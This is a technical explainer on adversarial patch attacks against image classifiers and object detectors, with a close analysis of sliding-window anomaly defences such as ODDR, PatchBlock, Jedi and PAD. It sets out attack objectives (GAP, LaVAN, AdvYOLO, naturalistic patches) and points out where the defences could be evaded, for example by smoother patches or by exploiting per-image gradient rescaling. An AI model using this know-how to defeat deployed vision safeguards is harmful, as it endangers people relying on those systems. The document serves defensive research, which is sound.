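# Finding and masking adversarial patches in images with sliding windows and anomaly detection

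## Adversarial patches and why a defender looks for local anomalies

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make an image model give a wrong answer. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital file or print it as a sticker and leave it where a camera will photograph it. The usual targets are classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Newer targets include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reviews patches that disrupt these models.

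A common defence is to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls this a prevailing paradigm among defences. Some of these defences slide a square window across the image, look for windows whose statistics differ from the rest, and overwrite the region containing them. The model does not need retraining, so an operator can add such a defence to a system already in use. However, these defences rely on patches looking unusual, so an attacker who knows this has a strong incentive to make them blend in.

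### Faint noise and patches

Earlier attacks on image models mostly added a disturbance δ to the whole image x, so that the model received x + δ. The attacker kept every entry of δ too small for a person to notice. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, point out that such an attack needs access to every pixel, which is rarely feasible outside the laboratory.

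A patch attacker gives up invisibility and most of the image, and in return may change the remaining pixels by any amount. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Anomaly Unveiled*, write the attacked image x* as

x* = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ P

where x is the original image, P is the patch, and m is a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In words: where m is 0, keep the original pixel; where m is 1, throw it away and put the patch's pixel there. Many papers call m a mask. It is the attacker's placement map, and has nothing to do with the defender's mask, which is the set of pixels that a defence decides to suppress.

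The formula replaces pixel values rather than adding to them, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) also draws this distinction between patches and traditional noise. If a pixel has brightness 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, faint noise might move it to 0.42, while a patch can set it to 0.95 regardless of its original value. Defences built to withstand small changes may therefore fail against patches. But a patch's changes are all in one place, where a defender might find and remove them.

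### The attacks in the later experiments

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, built the attack that later papers call the Google Adversarial Patch, GAP or GoogleAp. They wanted one patch that would work in any scene, so they searched for the P that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(P, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The attacker pastes the current patch into a random image, computes how each patch pixel affects the probability of ŷ, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Averaging over transformations is called Expectation over Transformation. In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence.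 With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, say that GAP patches need to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and they set out to make smaller ones. Their noise filled a square of 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, and covered no part of the main object. Training raised the target label's score while lowering that of the currently winning label. When a patch was trained for a single image and location, shifting it by one pixel restored the original label. Patches trained over many images and locations transferred better. With pixel values kept in the valid range, they made the target label the winner in 74.1% of attempts on images outside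 the training set.

Later papers run LaVAN in different ways. *Anomaly Unveiled* (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) fixes the LaVAN patch in the upper left corner and places the GAP patch at random, so its LaVAN results cover only one location. Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from these two attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists eight patch defences for classification, six with results on both GAP and LaVAN and two with results on LaVAN alone.

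Against detectors the standard attack is AdvYOLO, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed to hide people. A person holds a printed square, about 40 cm on a side, in front of the body, and the detector YOLOv2 no longer reports anyone there. The training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

The term L_nps penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. L_obj is the highest score the detector gives to the presence of any object, and α and β set the weight of the other two terms. On the INRIA set of pedestrian photographs, the best patch cut recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26.46%, while a patch of random noise cut it only to 87.14%. This suggests that most of the drop came from the patch's design rather than from covering part of the body.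 These figures are for digitally inserted patches. For the printed version, Thys and colleagues provide video footage but no recall figure.

Naturalistic patches are meant to pass as ordinary pictures. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images from a list of random numbers. They optimised those numbers instead of the pixels, so that each candidate patch still resembled a realistic picture, such as one of a dog. They also limited how far the numbers could change. A tighter limit makes the patch more realistic but weakens the attack.

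Hu and colleagues scored the result by average precision (AP), the standard measure for a detector, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right. They treated the detector's own output on unpatched images as the truth, so AP without a patch is 100% by definition. A plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's AP to 72.66%, the naturalistic patch trained on that detector lowered it to 12.06%, and AdvYOLO lowered it to 2.13%. Looking natural made the patch somewhat weaker, but it still removed most of the detector's AP. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) takes the same approach with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator.

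### What the attacker and the defender know

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) state the usual threat model most exactly in *PatchCleanser*. The attacker has arbitrary control over the pixels in a restricted region, which can lie anywhere on the image, but cannot change pixels outside it. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in their work on the window-based defence *ODDR* (outlier detection and dimension reduction), also assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters.

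The defender has much less information. They have a single image with no clean copy for comparison, and they don't know whether it contains a patch, where the patch might be, or how big it is. PatchCleanser does give the defender a conservative estimate of the patch size. Window-based defences don't formally assume this knowledge, but in practice tuning introduces some information about the patches. *Anomaly Unveiled*, for example, chose its window size based on accuracy on attacked images.

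The papers differ on whether the attacker also knows the defence. ODDR's threat model mentions only knowledge of the network under attack. In *PatchBlock*, a lighter defence of the same type for small devices, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker also knows the defence strategy. They concede that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of both the defence and the model, may reduce PatchBlock's margins. However, the attacks they name for their evaluation are GAP, LaVAN and AdvYOLO, all years older than PatchBlock.

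### The assumption that patches are odd

Window-based defences assume that a patch optimised to dominate a model's output tends to have pixel statistics unlike those of the scene around it. One reason to expect this comes from Sharma and colleagues, who argue that strong attacks need large changes with few constraints on their structure, and that an unconstrained search tends to settle on irregular patterns. *Anomaly Unveiled*, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, provides some direct evidence. It measured how far each window of a patched image lay from the image's overall distribution, and the distances formed two peaks, with the patch windows in the farther one.

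Adversarial patches tend to stand out from their surroundings, but this is an empirical regularity, not a guarantee. The GAP objective contains no term for the surrounding scene, so any patch that raises the probability of the target label will do, whether garish or plain. If most patches are garish, that is only because the search usually ends there, and an attacker can steer it elsewhere. AdvYOLO's smoothness term does so mildly, a generative network does so strongly, and Brown and colleagues found that a patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness. The ODDR paper claims that naturalistic patches are outliers too, which only experiments can settle. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because many patch-free photographs contain a shop sign or a patterned shirt that looks like nothing else in the frame.

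Researchers disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believed that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than real objects are. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to restore the right label. The patch was often not the main site of those changes, and in some images it contained few of them. This makes it harder for a defender to locate a patch from the pixels the network responds to, but it matters little for a method that uses only pixel statistics.

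### One photograph, four stages

A 38 × 38 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph covers 1,444 of the 50,176 pixels, or 2.9%. In this example, the patch's upper left corner is at column 100, row 60, counting from zero.

The defence first cuts the image into windows. ODDR uses windows of 20 × 20 pixels at steps of 10 pixels, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. This gives 441 windows, of which 25 touch the patch and only four lie wholly inside it.

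Next, the defence scores each window for how unusual it is within the image. The score might be the disorder of the window's pixel values or its distance from a typical window. The defence then applies a threshold or a ranking to the scores to flag the windows it judges anomalous.

The defence builds a mask from the flagged windows. The simplest mask is their union. If the defence flags only the four inner windows, the union is a square of 30 × 30 pixels, which covers 900 pixels of the patch and leaves a strip 8 pixels wide uncovered along two of its sides. If it flags all twenty-five, the union is 60 × 60 pixels and covers the whole patch, along with 2,156 pixels of the surrounding scene. ODDR instead centres a square of preset size on the highest-scoring window in a cluster.

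Finally, the defence suppresses what lies under the mask. *Anomaly Unveiled* fills each flagged window with the window's average colour. ODDR simplifies the region, keeping its broad structure but removing finer variation, and other defences fill the region in using its surroundings. The model then processes the altered image as usual. An unpatched photograph goes through the same four stages, and the model loses real information from any window flagged there.

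### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on images without a patch. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured on the model alone or with the defence running, in which case it also reflects any accuracy lost to the defence. On patched images, the share of right answers is called undefended accuracy without the defence and robust accuracy with it. For the classifier ResNet-50 and a GAP patch of 38 × 38 pixels, *Anomaly Unveiled* reports an undefended accuracy of 38.8% and a robust accuracy of 67.1%. The same comparisons apply to detectors, with AP in place of accuracy.

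The clean-image accuracies reported in this literature need careful reading. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe 81.2%, 78.4% and 74.2% as the baseline performance of their defence on clean ImageNet images for three networks. The same clean figures are reported for ODDR, a different defence, on the same networks. Two defences that alter images in different ways are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on all three networks, so these are most likely the accuracies of the undefended models.

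All the window-based defences described so far are empirical. Their robust accuracy is measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can lower it. A certified defence can prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size will change the answer. Xiang and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the share of labelled test images for which this proof succeeds. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy is 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the image, and its clean accuracy with the defence on is 83.9%. *MRCert* (2026) distinguishes certified recovery, which aims to return the right label, from the weaker certified detection, which only raises a warning.

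A certified accuracy of 62.1% and an empirical accuracy of 67.1% are therefore not directly comparable. The certified figure is a lower bound that holds against every attacker within the threat model, including one who has read the defence's code, while the empirical figure is the accuracy measured under one particular attack.

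## Cutting the image into overlapping windows

The kernel size k is the side of each window in pixels, and the stride s is the number of pixels the window moves at each step. The defence places a k × k window in the upper left corner of the image, copies the pixels under it, moves the window s pixels to the right and copies again. At the end of the row, it returns the window to the left edge, moves it down s pixels and repeats. Neighbouring windows overlap if s is smaller than k. In ODDR, Chattopadhyay and colleagues then flatten each copy into a list of numbers, so a colour window of 20 × 20 pixels becomes 1,200 values.

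The choice of windows limits what the later stages can achieve. An anomaly detector can only flag the windows it is given, and if even the window that best covers a patch is mostly background, the patch is harder to detect.

### Counting the windows

On an image W pixels wide, the left edge of a window can stand at column 0, s, 2s and so on, up to W − k. The same holds for the top edge, so a square image gives

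(⌊(W − k)/s⌋ + 1)²

windows, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A pixel well away from the border lies under about k/s windows in each direction, and so under about (k/s)² in all. The figure is exact when s divides k.

If a patch of side p has its left edge at column a, a window overlaps it horizontally when the window's left edge lies between a − k + 1 and a + p − 1, a range of p + k − 1 columns. Windows start every s columns, so the number that start in this range is (p + k − 1)/s, rounded down or up depending on how the patch lines up with the grid. Squaring the two rounded values gives the minimum and maximum number of windows that overlap the patch.

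*PatchGuard* (2020), a certified defence, uses the same formula to count how many of a network's internal features a patch can corrupt. Each feature in its networks depends on only a small square of the image, of side r, and a patch can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis. The ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, which is needed because a proof has to allow for the worst alignment.

A window lies wholly inside the patch only if its left edge falls between a and a + p − k, a run of p − k + 1 columns. When that run is at least s columns long it must include a window edge, so the patch is sure to contain a whole window only if

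p − k + 1 ≥ s

or, put the other way, if p is at least k + s − 1. With a shorter run it depends on the alignment. If the patch is smaller than the window, no window can fit inside it.

### Two published settings compared

In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used k = 40 and s = 8, and in ODDR they used k = 20 and s = 10. The table applies the formulas to both settings, written 40/8 and 20/10, for a 38-pixel patch away from the border of a 224-pixel image. The entries were calculated from the published settings, and the papers do not report them.

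| | 40/8 | 20/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows in the image | 576 | 441 |
| Windows over each interior pixel | 25 | 4 |
| Windows touching the patch | 81 to 100 | 25 to 36 |
| Windows wholly inside the patch | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Smallest patch sure to contain a window | 47 pixels | 29 pixels |
| Side of the square that all touching windows cover | 104 to 112 pixels | 60 to 70 pixels |
| IoU of that square with the patch | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.29 to 0.40 |

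The last two rows show what would happen if a defence blanked every window that touches the patch. In the photograph from the earlier example, the patch covers 2.9% of the image. At 40/8, 100 windows touch it, and together they cover exactly 25% of the image. At 20/10, the windows that touch it cover 7.2%.

A real defence will not flag all of these windows, because many contain very little of the patch. In the same example, only 12 of the 100 touching windows at 40/8 are more than half patch, compared with 9 of the 25 at 20/10. The result therefore depends heavily on the detector's threshold, and the large kernel does well if that threshold is very strict. At 40/8, the best-placed window has an IoU of 0.67 to 0.90 with the patch, since the two are almost the same size. A single 20-pixel window inside the patch has an IoU of only 0.28, so the defence needs several of them to build a good mask.

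The window size also affects how rare the patch looks. Outlier detectors generally assume that anomalies are a small minority. The patch touches 14% to 17% of the windows at 40/8 and 6% to 8% at 20/10, so the larger window fits that assumption less well.

A 38-pixel patch in the top-left corner of the image touches only 25 windows at 40/8, about a quarter to a third of the usual number, because no window can start above it or to its left. The LaVAN patch in *Anomaly Unveiled*, which has a fixed corner position, therefore appears in far fewer windows than a typical GAP patch. At 20/10, the windows also miss a 4-pixel-wide strip along the right and bottom edges unless the defence pads the image.

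### What overlap buys

The main reason to overlap windows is that a short stride ensures some window lines up fairly well with the patch, wherever it is. With 40-pixel windows, a 38-pixel patch and a stride of 8, the best-placed window is always at least 77% patch. Without overlap, the defence would need only 25 windows, but the patch could fall across the corner where four of them meet. Each of the four would then hold just 19 × 19 of the patch's pixels, so no window would be more than 23% patch.

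Overlap can also make the mask fit the patch more closely. The square of 104 to 112 pixels in the table comes from blanking a pixel if any window over it is flagged. A defence could instead blank a pixel only if every window over it is flagged. If the detector flagged all the windows touching the patch and no others, this stricter rule would give a square of 40 to 48 pixels at 40/8 (IoU 0.63 to 0.90) and 40 to 50 pixels at 20/10 (IoU 0.58 to 0.90). The large kernel's disadvantage would almost completely disappear, leaving an error of up to s − 1 pixels on each side of the patch.

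However, this is a best case, because it requires the detector to flag even windows that contain only a strip of the patch a few pixels wide. If the detector flags only the 12 windows that are more than half patch, no pixel has all 25 of its windows flagged, and the mask is empty. A workable rule would have to lie between "any" and "every". *Anomaly Unveiled* overwrites each flagged window in full, which amounts to the "any" rule.

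### Small windows against large ones

A small window locates the patch more precisely and is less likely to dilute it with the surrounding image. A 15-pixel patch fills at most 14% of a 40-pixel window but up to 56% of a 20-pixel one, so small windows are more useful when a defender expects small patches.

Larger windows give the defence more pixels for each statistical estimate. A 20 × 20 window has 400 pixels, while a 50 × 50 window has 2,500. This affects entropy, for example, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values are. Random noise over 256 brightness levels has an entropy of 8 bits per pixel, but 400 pixels are too few to fill 256 levels evenly. A plain count of the values would therefore give about 7.5 bits on average in a 20-pixel window and about 7.9 in a 50-pixel window. The measured entropy of a plain wall would be close to its true, low value at either size. Small windows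 therefore narrow the gap between a noisy patch and a quiet background, and also make each measurement less stable.

The published evidence for that gap comes from one window size. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 × 50 crops of ordinary photographs with 50 × 50 windows taken from adversarial patches. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, although the photographs varied a lot and the two distributions overlapped slightly. The overlap would probably be larger with 20-pixel windows, but the comparison does not test this.

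*Jujutsu* (2021) varies the size of a kernel, but in a different kind of defence. It looks for patches in a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the model's answer, after smoothing the map by averaging over a square. A small kernel lowered detection recall, the share of patched images that the defence catches, which was 93.28% with a kernel of 11 pixels. According to the paper, ordinary objects still stand out in the map after light smoothing, whereas heavier smoothing makes them fade and leaves the patch. *Jujutsu* uses 51 pixels to balance several measures. This supports averaging over a wide area only loosely, because the kernel smooths a saliency map and does not cut up the image. Recall also doesn't measure how well a mask fits.

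In some defences the kernel size also determines which parts of the image are compared. *PAD* (2024) scores each window by how much information it shares with the four windows of the same size above, below, left and right of it. If these windows lie edge to edge, the comparison spans three window widths. With a window much smaller than the patch, some comparisons would be between two parts of the patch. A larger window would compare the patch with its surroundings, which is the contrast the method is meant to detect.

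### The price of a short stride

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of windows, since the count grows as 1/s². With k = 40 on a 224-pixel image, a stride of 16 gives 144 windows, a stride of 8 gives 576, a stride of 4 gives 2,209, and a stride of 1 gives 34,225.

The total amount of computation depends on what the next stage does with the windows. ODDR's detector takes time proportional to the number of windows. *Anomaly Unveiled* uses DBSCAN, which groups similar windows, and the version printed in the paper compares each window with all the others. The number of comparisons then grows as 1/s⁴, so reducing the stride s from 8 to 4 multiplies it by about 15. In PatchBlock, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each window only with its immediate neighbours, so the number of comparisons is proportional to the number of windows.

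According to the PatchBlock paper, larger kernels produce fewer windows and speed up processing, possibly with less accurate detection, while smaller kernels give finer detail but require more computation. Larger kernels are faster only if the stride grows with them. With a stride of half the kernel size, going from a 20-pixel to a 40-pixel kernel cuts the number of windows from 441 to 100. With the stride fixed at 8 pixels, the number falls only from 676 to 576, and because each window has four times as many pixels, the total number of pixel values to process more than triples.

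Searching in two passes can make a short stride practical. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) does this with masks. Its method first slides a large mask over the image until one position covers the patch, then tries smaller masks only where they intersect the large one. A window-based defence could check far fewer windows this way. At a stride of 2, a 224-pixel image contains 10,609 windows of 20 pixels, but a 60-pixel square picked out by a coarse pass contains only 441.

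Borrowing this idea presents two difficulties. If the coarse pass picks the wrong region, the fine pass never covers the right one. An anomaly detector also needs ordinary windows for comparison, and these may be scarce in a region that is mostly patch, so the fine pass would have to keep a sample of windows from the rest of the image.

### How the published values were chosen

In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried kernels from 40 down to 20 pixels and strides from 5 to 10. They chose a kernel of 40 and a stride of 8 because these gave the highest classifier accuracy on the repaired images, but the paper doesn't report the accuracies for the other settings. The chosen kernel was the largest tested, so a larger one might have done better. The patches in the experiments were 38 to 50 pixels wide, about the same as the chosen kernel, so there is little reason to expect 40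 to be the right value for much smaller or larger patches.

Those patch sizes allow a rough check on whether fitting a whole window inside the patch matters. At 40/8, no window fits inside a 38-pixel patch. For a patch placed at random away from the border, the chance that at least one fits is about 6% at 41 pixels and 39% at 44 pixels, and from 47 pixels it is certain. If fitting a whole window mattered much, robust accuracy should rise with patch size. Averaged over the paper's three networks on ImageNet with GAP patches, it stays between 64.8% and 65.4% at all five sizes. Larger patches are also stronger attacks, which could hide a benefit, as undefended accuracy falls from 39.3% to 4.4% over the same range. Still, the defence clearly works on patches that contain no whole window, so a window that is four-fifths patch seems to be anomalous enough to detect.

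The published settings are hard to reconcile on a 224-pixel image. DBSCAN needs a minimum number of similar windows to form a normal group, and the paper gives this minimum as 1,201. Using 40-pixel windows with a stride of 8 produces only 576, so no group could form and the method would label the whole image as anomalous. An image at least 312 pixels wide would provide enough windows, as would a stride of 5 on a 224-pixel image, which gives 1,369. The published settings may also contain a misprint.

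ODDR divides its settings into "active" ones, which strongly affect performance, and "passive" ones, which matter less and stay the same across most experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues classify kernel size (k) and stride (s) as passive, with k between 20 and 40 and s always equal to k/2. They don't report accuracy for different kernel sizes to support this.

The kernel size is unlikely to be passive on its own, though it may well be when someone retunes the other settings around it. ODDR ignores any cluster of flagged windows below a minimum size, which the paper puts at 20 to 30 windows. At k = 20, a 38-pixel patch touches 25 to 36 windows, so it can reach the minimum if the detector flags most of them. At k = 40 and s = 20, the same patch touches only 9 to 16 windows, so it cannot form a large enough cluster unless the detector also flags some of the surrounding background. Changing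 the kernel size within the stated range would therefore require changing the minimum cluster size too.

PatchBlock uses k = 50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they found by experiment that this value balances accuracy and running time, but they report no stride and no results for other values of k. They give only one value for two image sizes, 224 pixels wide for classification and 416 for person detection, although a 50-pixel window covers 5% of the smaller image and 1.4% of the larger one. A 38-pixel patch would fill at most 58% of the window.

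*Local Gradients Smoothing* uses much smaller blocks. In all its experiments they are 15 × 15 pixels and overlap by 5, giving a stride of 10. This produces 841 blocks on its 299-pixel images, and any patch at least 24 pixels wide is sure to contain a whole block. Its smallest patch is 42 pixels wide, so it always contains several. Small blocks suit this defence because it measures sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which are visible over very short distances.

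The kernels range from 15 to 50 pixels. Three of these defences use 20, 40 and 50, although they come from largely the same group of researchers and were tested against the same two attacks on classifiers. Either accuracy is not very sensitive to kernel size, or the best size depends on the detector that follows. The published results don't show which explanation is right, because the defences also differ in several other ways.

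### Mask overlap at different window sizes

The most useful experiment would hold the detector fixed, vary k and s, and measure the IoU between the mask and the true patch. None of the three papers by Chattopadhyay and colleagues includes it. ODDR compares mask overlap only once, between two outlier detectors. The supplement to *PAD* tests the two parts of its score separately and compares two ways of filling in the patch, but it does not vary the window. It scales one kernel to the image, dividing the shorter side by 80, but uses that kernel to clean up the finished mask.

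Tarchoun and colleagues come closest. They searched for the window size and padding that maximised Jedi's performance, and they describe the search in their supplementary material. They give no rule for deriving either value from the image or the expected patch.

Choosing k by downstream accuracy is a reasonable shortcut, since accuracy is what the operator cares about. But a setting may score well either because its masks fit closely or because the classifier still works with large holes in the image. In the second case, the same setting could fail with a small-object detector, where a hole of 100 pixels may remove the object as well as the patch.

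Using windows of several sizes would make the defence less dependent on one kernel size, and need not take much computation. On a 224-pixel image, a pass at k = 20 and s = 10 plus another at k = 40 and s = 20 needs 541 windows, fewer than the 576 needed for a single pass at k = 40 and s = 8. The defence would have to score each size separately, because 20-pixel and 40-pixel windows produce different values for the same texture. *Anomaly Unveiled*, ODDR and PatchBlock all use a single size for each image, so they don't measure what a second size would add.

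*DiffPAD* (2025) restores a shrunken copy of the image with a diffusion model, then uses a sliding window to locate the patch. It relies on a relationship that the paper derives between the size of a patch and the error in the restored image. A defence that can estimate patch size this way could fit its window to each patch, instead of using one tuned on patches of 38 to 50 pixels. But running a diffusion model on every image gives up much of the simplicity that makes window-based defences attractive.

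## Scoring each window by a chosen statistic

One way to score the windows is to choose in advance a feature typical of patches, such as sharp changes in brightness or a wide spread of pixel values, and compute a statistic that measures it. Every such statistic also responds to some ordinary content, so the choice of statistic largely determines which harmless parts of an image the defence flags by mistake.

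### Gradients

*Local Gradients Smoothing* relies on the observation that patch noise changes sharply from one pixel to the next. For each pixel, the method computes the gradient magnitude

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

where the two derivatives are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally and vertically. It then rescales the result within the image:

g = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min)

The flattest pixel in the image now has g = 0 and the sharpest has g = 1. The defence averages g over each 15 × 15 block and flags the block if the average exceeds 0.1. It sets g to zero in all unflagged blocks. This limits smoothing to the flagged blocks, because smoothing all the sharp pixels in an image damaged real objects and lowered accuracy on unpatched images.

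A block can pass the threshold without looking like noise. Suppose a 15-by-15-pixel block is blank except for a one-pixel-wide line of full-strength gradient running from top to bottom. Its average is 15/225, or 0.067, so the defence does not flag it. Two such lines, like the two sides of a lamp post, give 0.133, and the defence flags the block. *PAD* shows an example of the method removing edge lines from a scene and leaving a natural-looking patch in place. Larger blocks are less likely to be flagged because of outlines. *PAD*'s comparisons used 30-pixel blocks, in which the same two lines would average only 0.067.

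The threshold is 0.1 for every image, but the gradients it is applied to are rescaled by the largest gradient in each image. For example, a fairly smooth patch might have gradients that average 15 brightness levels. If the sharpest gradient in the scene is 100 levels, the patch scores 0.15 and the defence flags it. Adding a hard black-and-white edge with a gradient of 250 to the scene lowers the patch's score to 0.06, and the defence misses it. In a foggy photograph with no strong edges, the rescaling exaggerates weak ones, so ordinary texture may exceed the threshold.

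An attacker can also lower this score directly. The smoothness term in AdvYOLO's training already does so to some extent.

### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the value of a pixel picked at random from a window. If a fraction p(v) of the pixels has the value v, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

A window of 4 × 4 pixels on a plain wall might have 12 pixels at brightness 120 and 4 at brightness 121. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. In a noisy window of the same size, all 16 pixels might have different values. Each fraction is then 1/16, and H = 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits, the maximum for 16 pixels.

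Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. A piece of evening sky that passes smoothly through 16 neighbouring shades also scores 4 bits, although its gradients are tiny, whereas a black-and-white checkerboard scores only 1 bit, although its pixels differ as much as possible. Random noise scores high on both gradients and entropy, but smooth shading and bold two-colour patterns can score high on one and low on the other. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) use edge detection to find patches, on the grounds that patches are high-entropy regions full of edges and details.

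Jedi slides a window over the image and records the entropy at each position to produce a heat map. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that a natural image is partly predictable from its surroundings, whereas a patch packs a lot of information into a small area. They also tracked the entropy of a GAP patch as an optimiser created it from a uniform square. The entropy quickly rose above the average for natural crops and came close to that of random noise. This measurement supports the method better than the argument does, because predictability depends on how pixels are arranged, which this kind of entropy ignores.

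The defence keeps the parts of the heat map above the threshold

thr = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image) σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images from the same dataset or application. The operator chooses w_tolerance according to how many false alarms are acceptable. The other weight, w_image, adjusts the threshold to the spread of entropy in the current image, although the paper's main text gives no formula for it. If clean windows averaged 4.5 bits with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights added up to 1.5, the threshold would be 6 bits. If w_image rose by 0.5 for a busy forest scene, the threshold would be 6.5.

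Tarchoun and colleagues first tried fixed thresholds between about 5.0 and 6.1 bits. They concluded that outdoor scenes vary too much for a single threshold to work across images.

Images of forests and city streets have high entropy even without a patch. According to Tarchoun and colleagues, high-entropy areas in natural images are scattered because they mostly follow edges, while a patch produces a compact cluster. Their method, Jedi, therefore discards scattered areas before an autoencoder, a small trained network, completes the shape of the mask. A hedge or a gravel path could still produce a compact cluster.

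*PAD* found that Jedi's performance was unstable because of high-entropy regions outside the patch, and retuned Jedi's default settings for some patches because they worked poorly. PAD is a competing method, but the problem is plausible because a mean and standard deviation taken from one set of photographs may not fit another.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one window reveals about another. If p(a, b) is the fraction of positions at which window A has the value a and window B has the value b, then

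I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains about a pixel of A once the matching pixel of B is known. The table shows this calculation for windows of four pixels, each 0 or 1.

| Window A | Window B | H(A) | H(B) | I(A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
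| 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The mutual information between two windows cannot exceed the smaller of their entropies. A low value may therefore mean that the windows have unrelated contents, as in the third row, or that one of them is nearly blank, as in the fourth.

PAD scores each window by its average mutual information with its four neighbours. Its rationale is that an attacker makes the patch separately from the scene, so the surroundings provide no information about it and patch windows should score low. In PatchBlock, however, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report abnormally high mutual information on patches.

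Part of the contradiction comes from the definitions. The PatchBlock paper uses the term for the dependence between the colour channels inside a window, between a window and the whole image, and between a window and its neighbours. It reports the high values for the colour channels. This finding is compatible with PAD's claim, because a patch whose red, green and blue values are closely linked can still be unrelated to the wall behind it. For the comparison with neighbours, the PatchBlock paper predicts that a patch will cause significant deviations but does not specify their direction.

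PAD's equations seem to contradict its text. They average the mutual information, rescale it to a range from 0 to 255, add a second map and set everything below a threshold to zero. No step turns low values into high ones, so the equations, read literally, keep the windows that share the most information with their neighbours, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The working program may invert the map in a step that the equations leave out, or patches may score high in practice.

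A window has too few pixels for a reliable estimate of mutual information. Two unrelated 20 × 20 windows of random noise with 256 brightness levels have a true mutual information of zero. Mutual information equals H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), where H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two windows and H(A, B) is the entropy of the pixel pairs. Each window has a measured entropy of about 7.47 bits. The 400 pairs are spread over 65,536 possible combinations and hardly ever repeat, so their measured entropy is about 8.64 bits, almost the maximum for 400 pairs. The formula then gives 7.47 + 7.47 − 8.64, or about 6.3 bits instead of zero. Two windows of plain wall with eight brightness levels could not score above 3 bits.

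A simple count of pixel values would therefore give noisy patches a high score even if they were independent of their surroundings. With PatchBlock's 50-pixel windows, the error for random noise would still be about 4.6 bits. Grouping the brightness levels into fewer bins would reduce it, but the equations in the two papers do not specify the binning. Windows smaller than the patch may also raise the score, since some of their neighbours belong to the same patch.

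How much the direction matters depends on the next stage. PatchBlock uses an isolation forest, which flags values unlike the rest, whether high or low. PAD's threshold works in one direction only, so the wrong sign would make it keep the wrong windows. PAD's mutual-information map does seem to work in the actual program. When *PAD* used it alone to protect the detector YOLOv8n, the mean AP was higher than Jedi's for all five patches compared.

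The sign also determines which ordinary content causes false alarms. If low values are suspicious, false alarms can come from a clear sky, which has little information to share, or from a poster or television screen whose content is unrelated to the room around it. If high values are suspicious, false alarms are more likely to come from detailed textures that repeat from one window to the next, such as tiles. PAD claims to handle busy backgrounds better than entropy methods do, because neighbouring parts of a background remain related however complicated they are.

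### Comparing only with the neighbours

PatchBlock originally compared each window with the whole image, which took too long for live use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead compared each window with its immediate neighbours and computed the scores in parallel. The time for this step fell from about 250 ms to 60 ms per image on a laptop.

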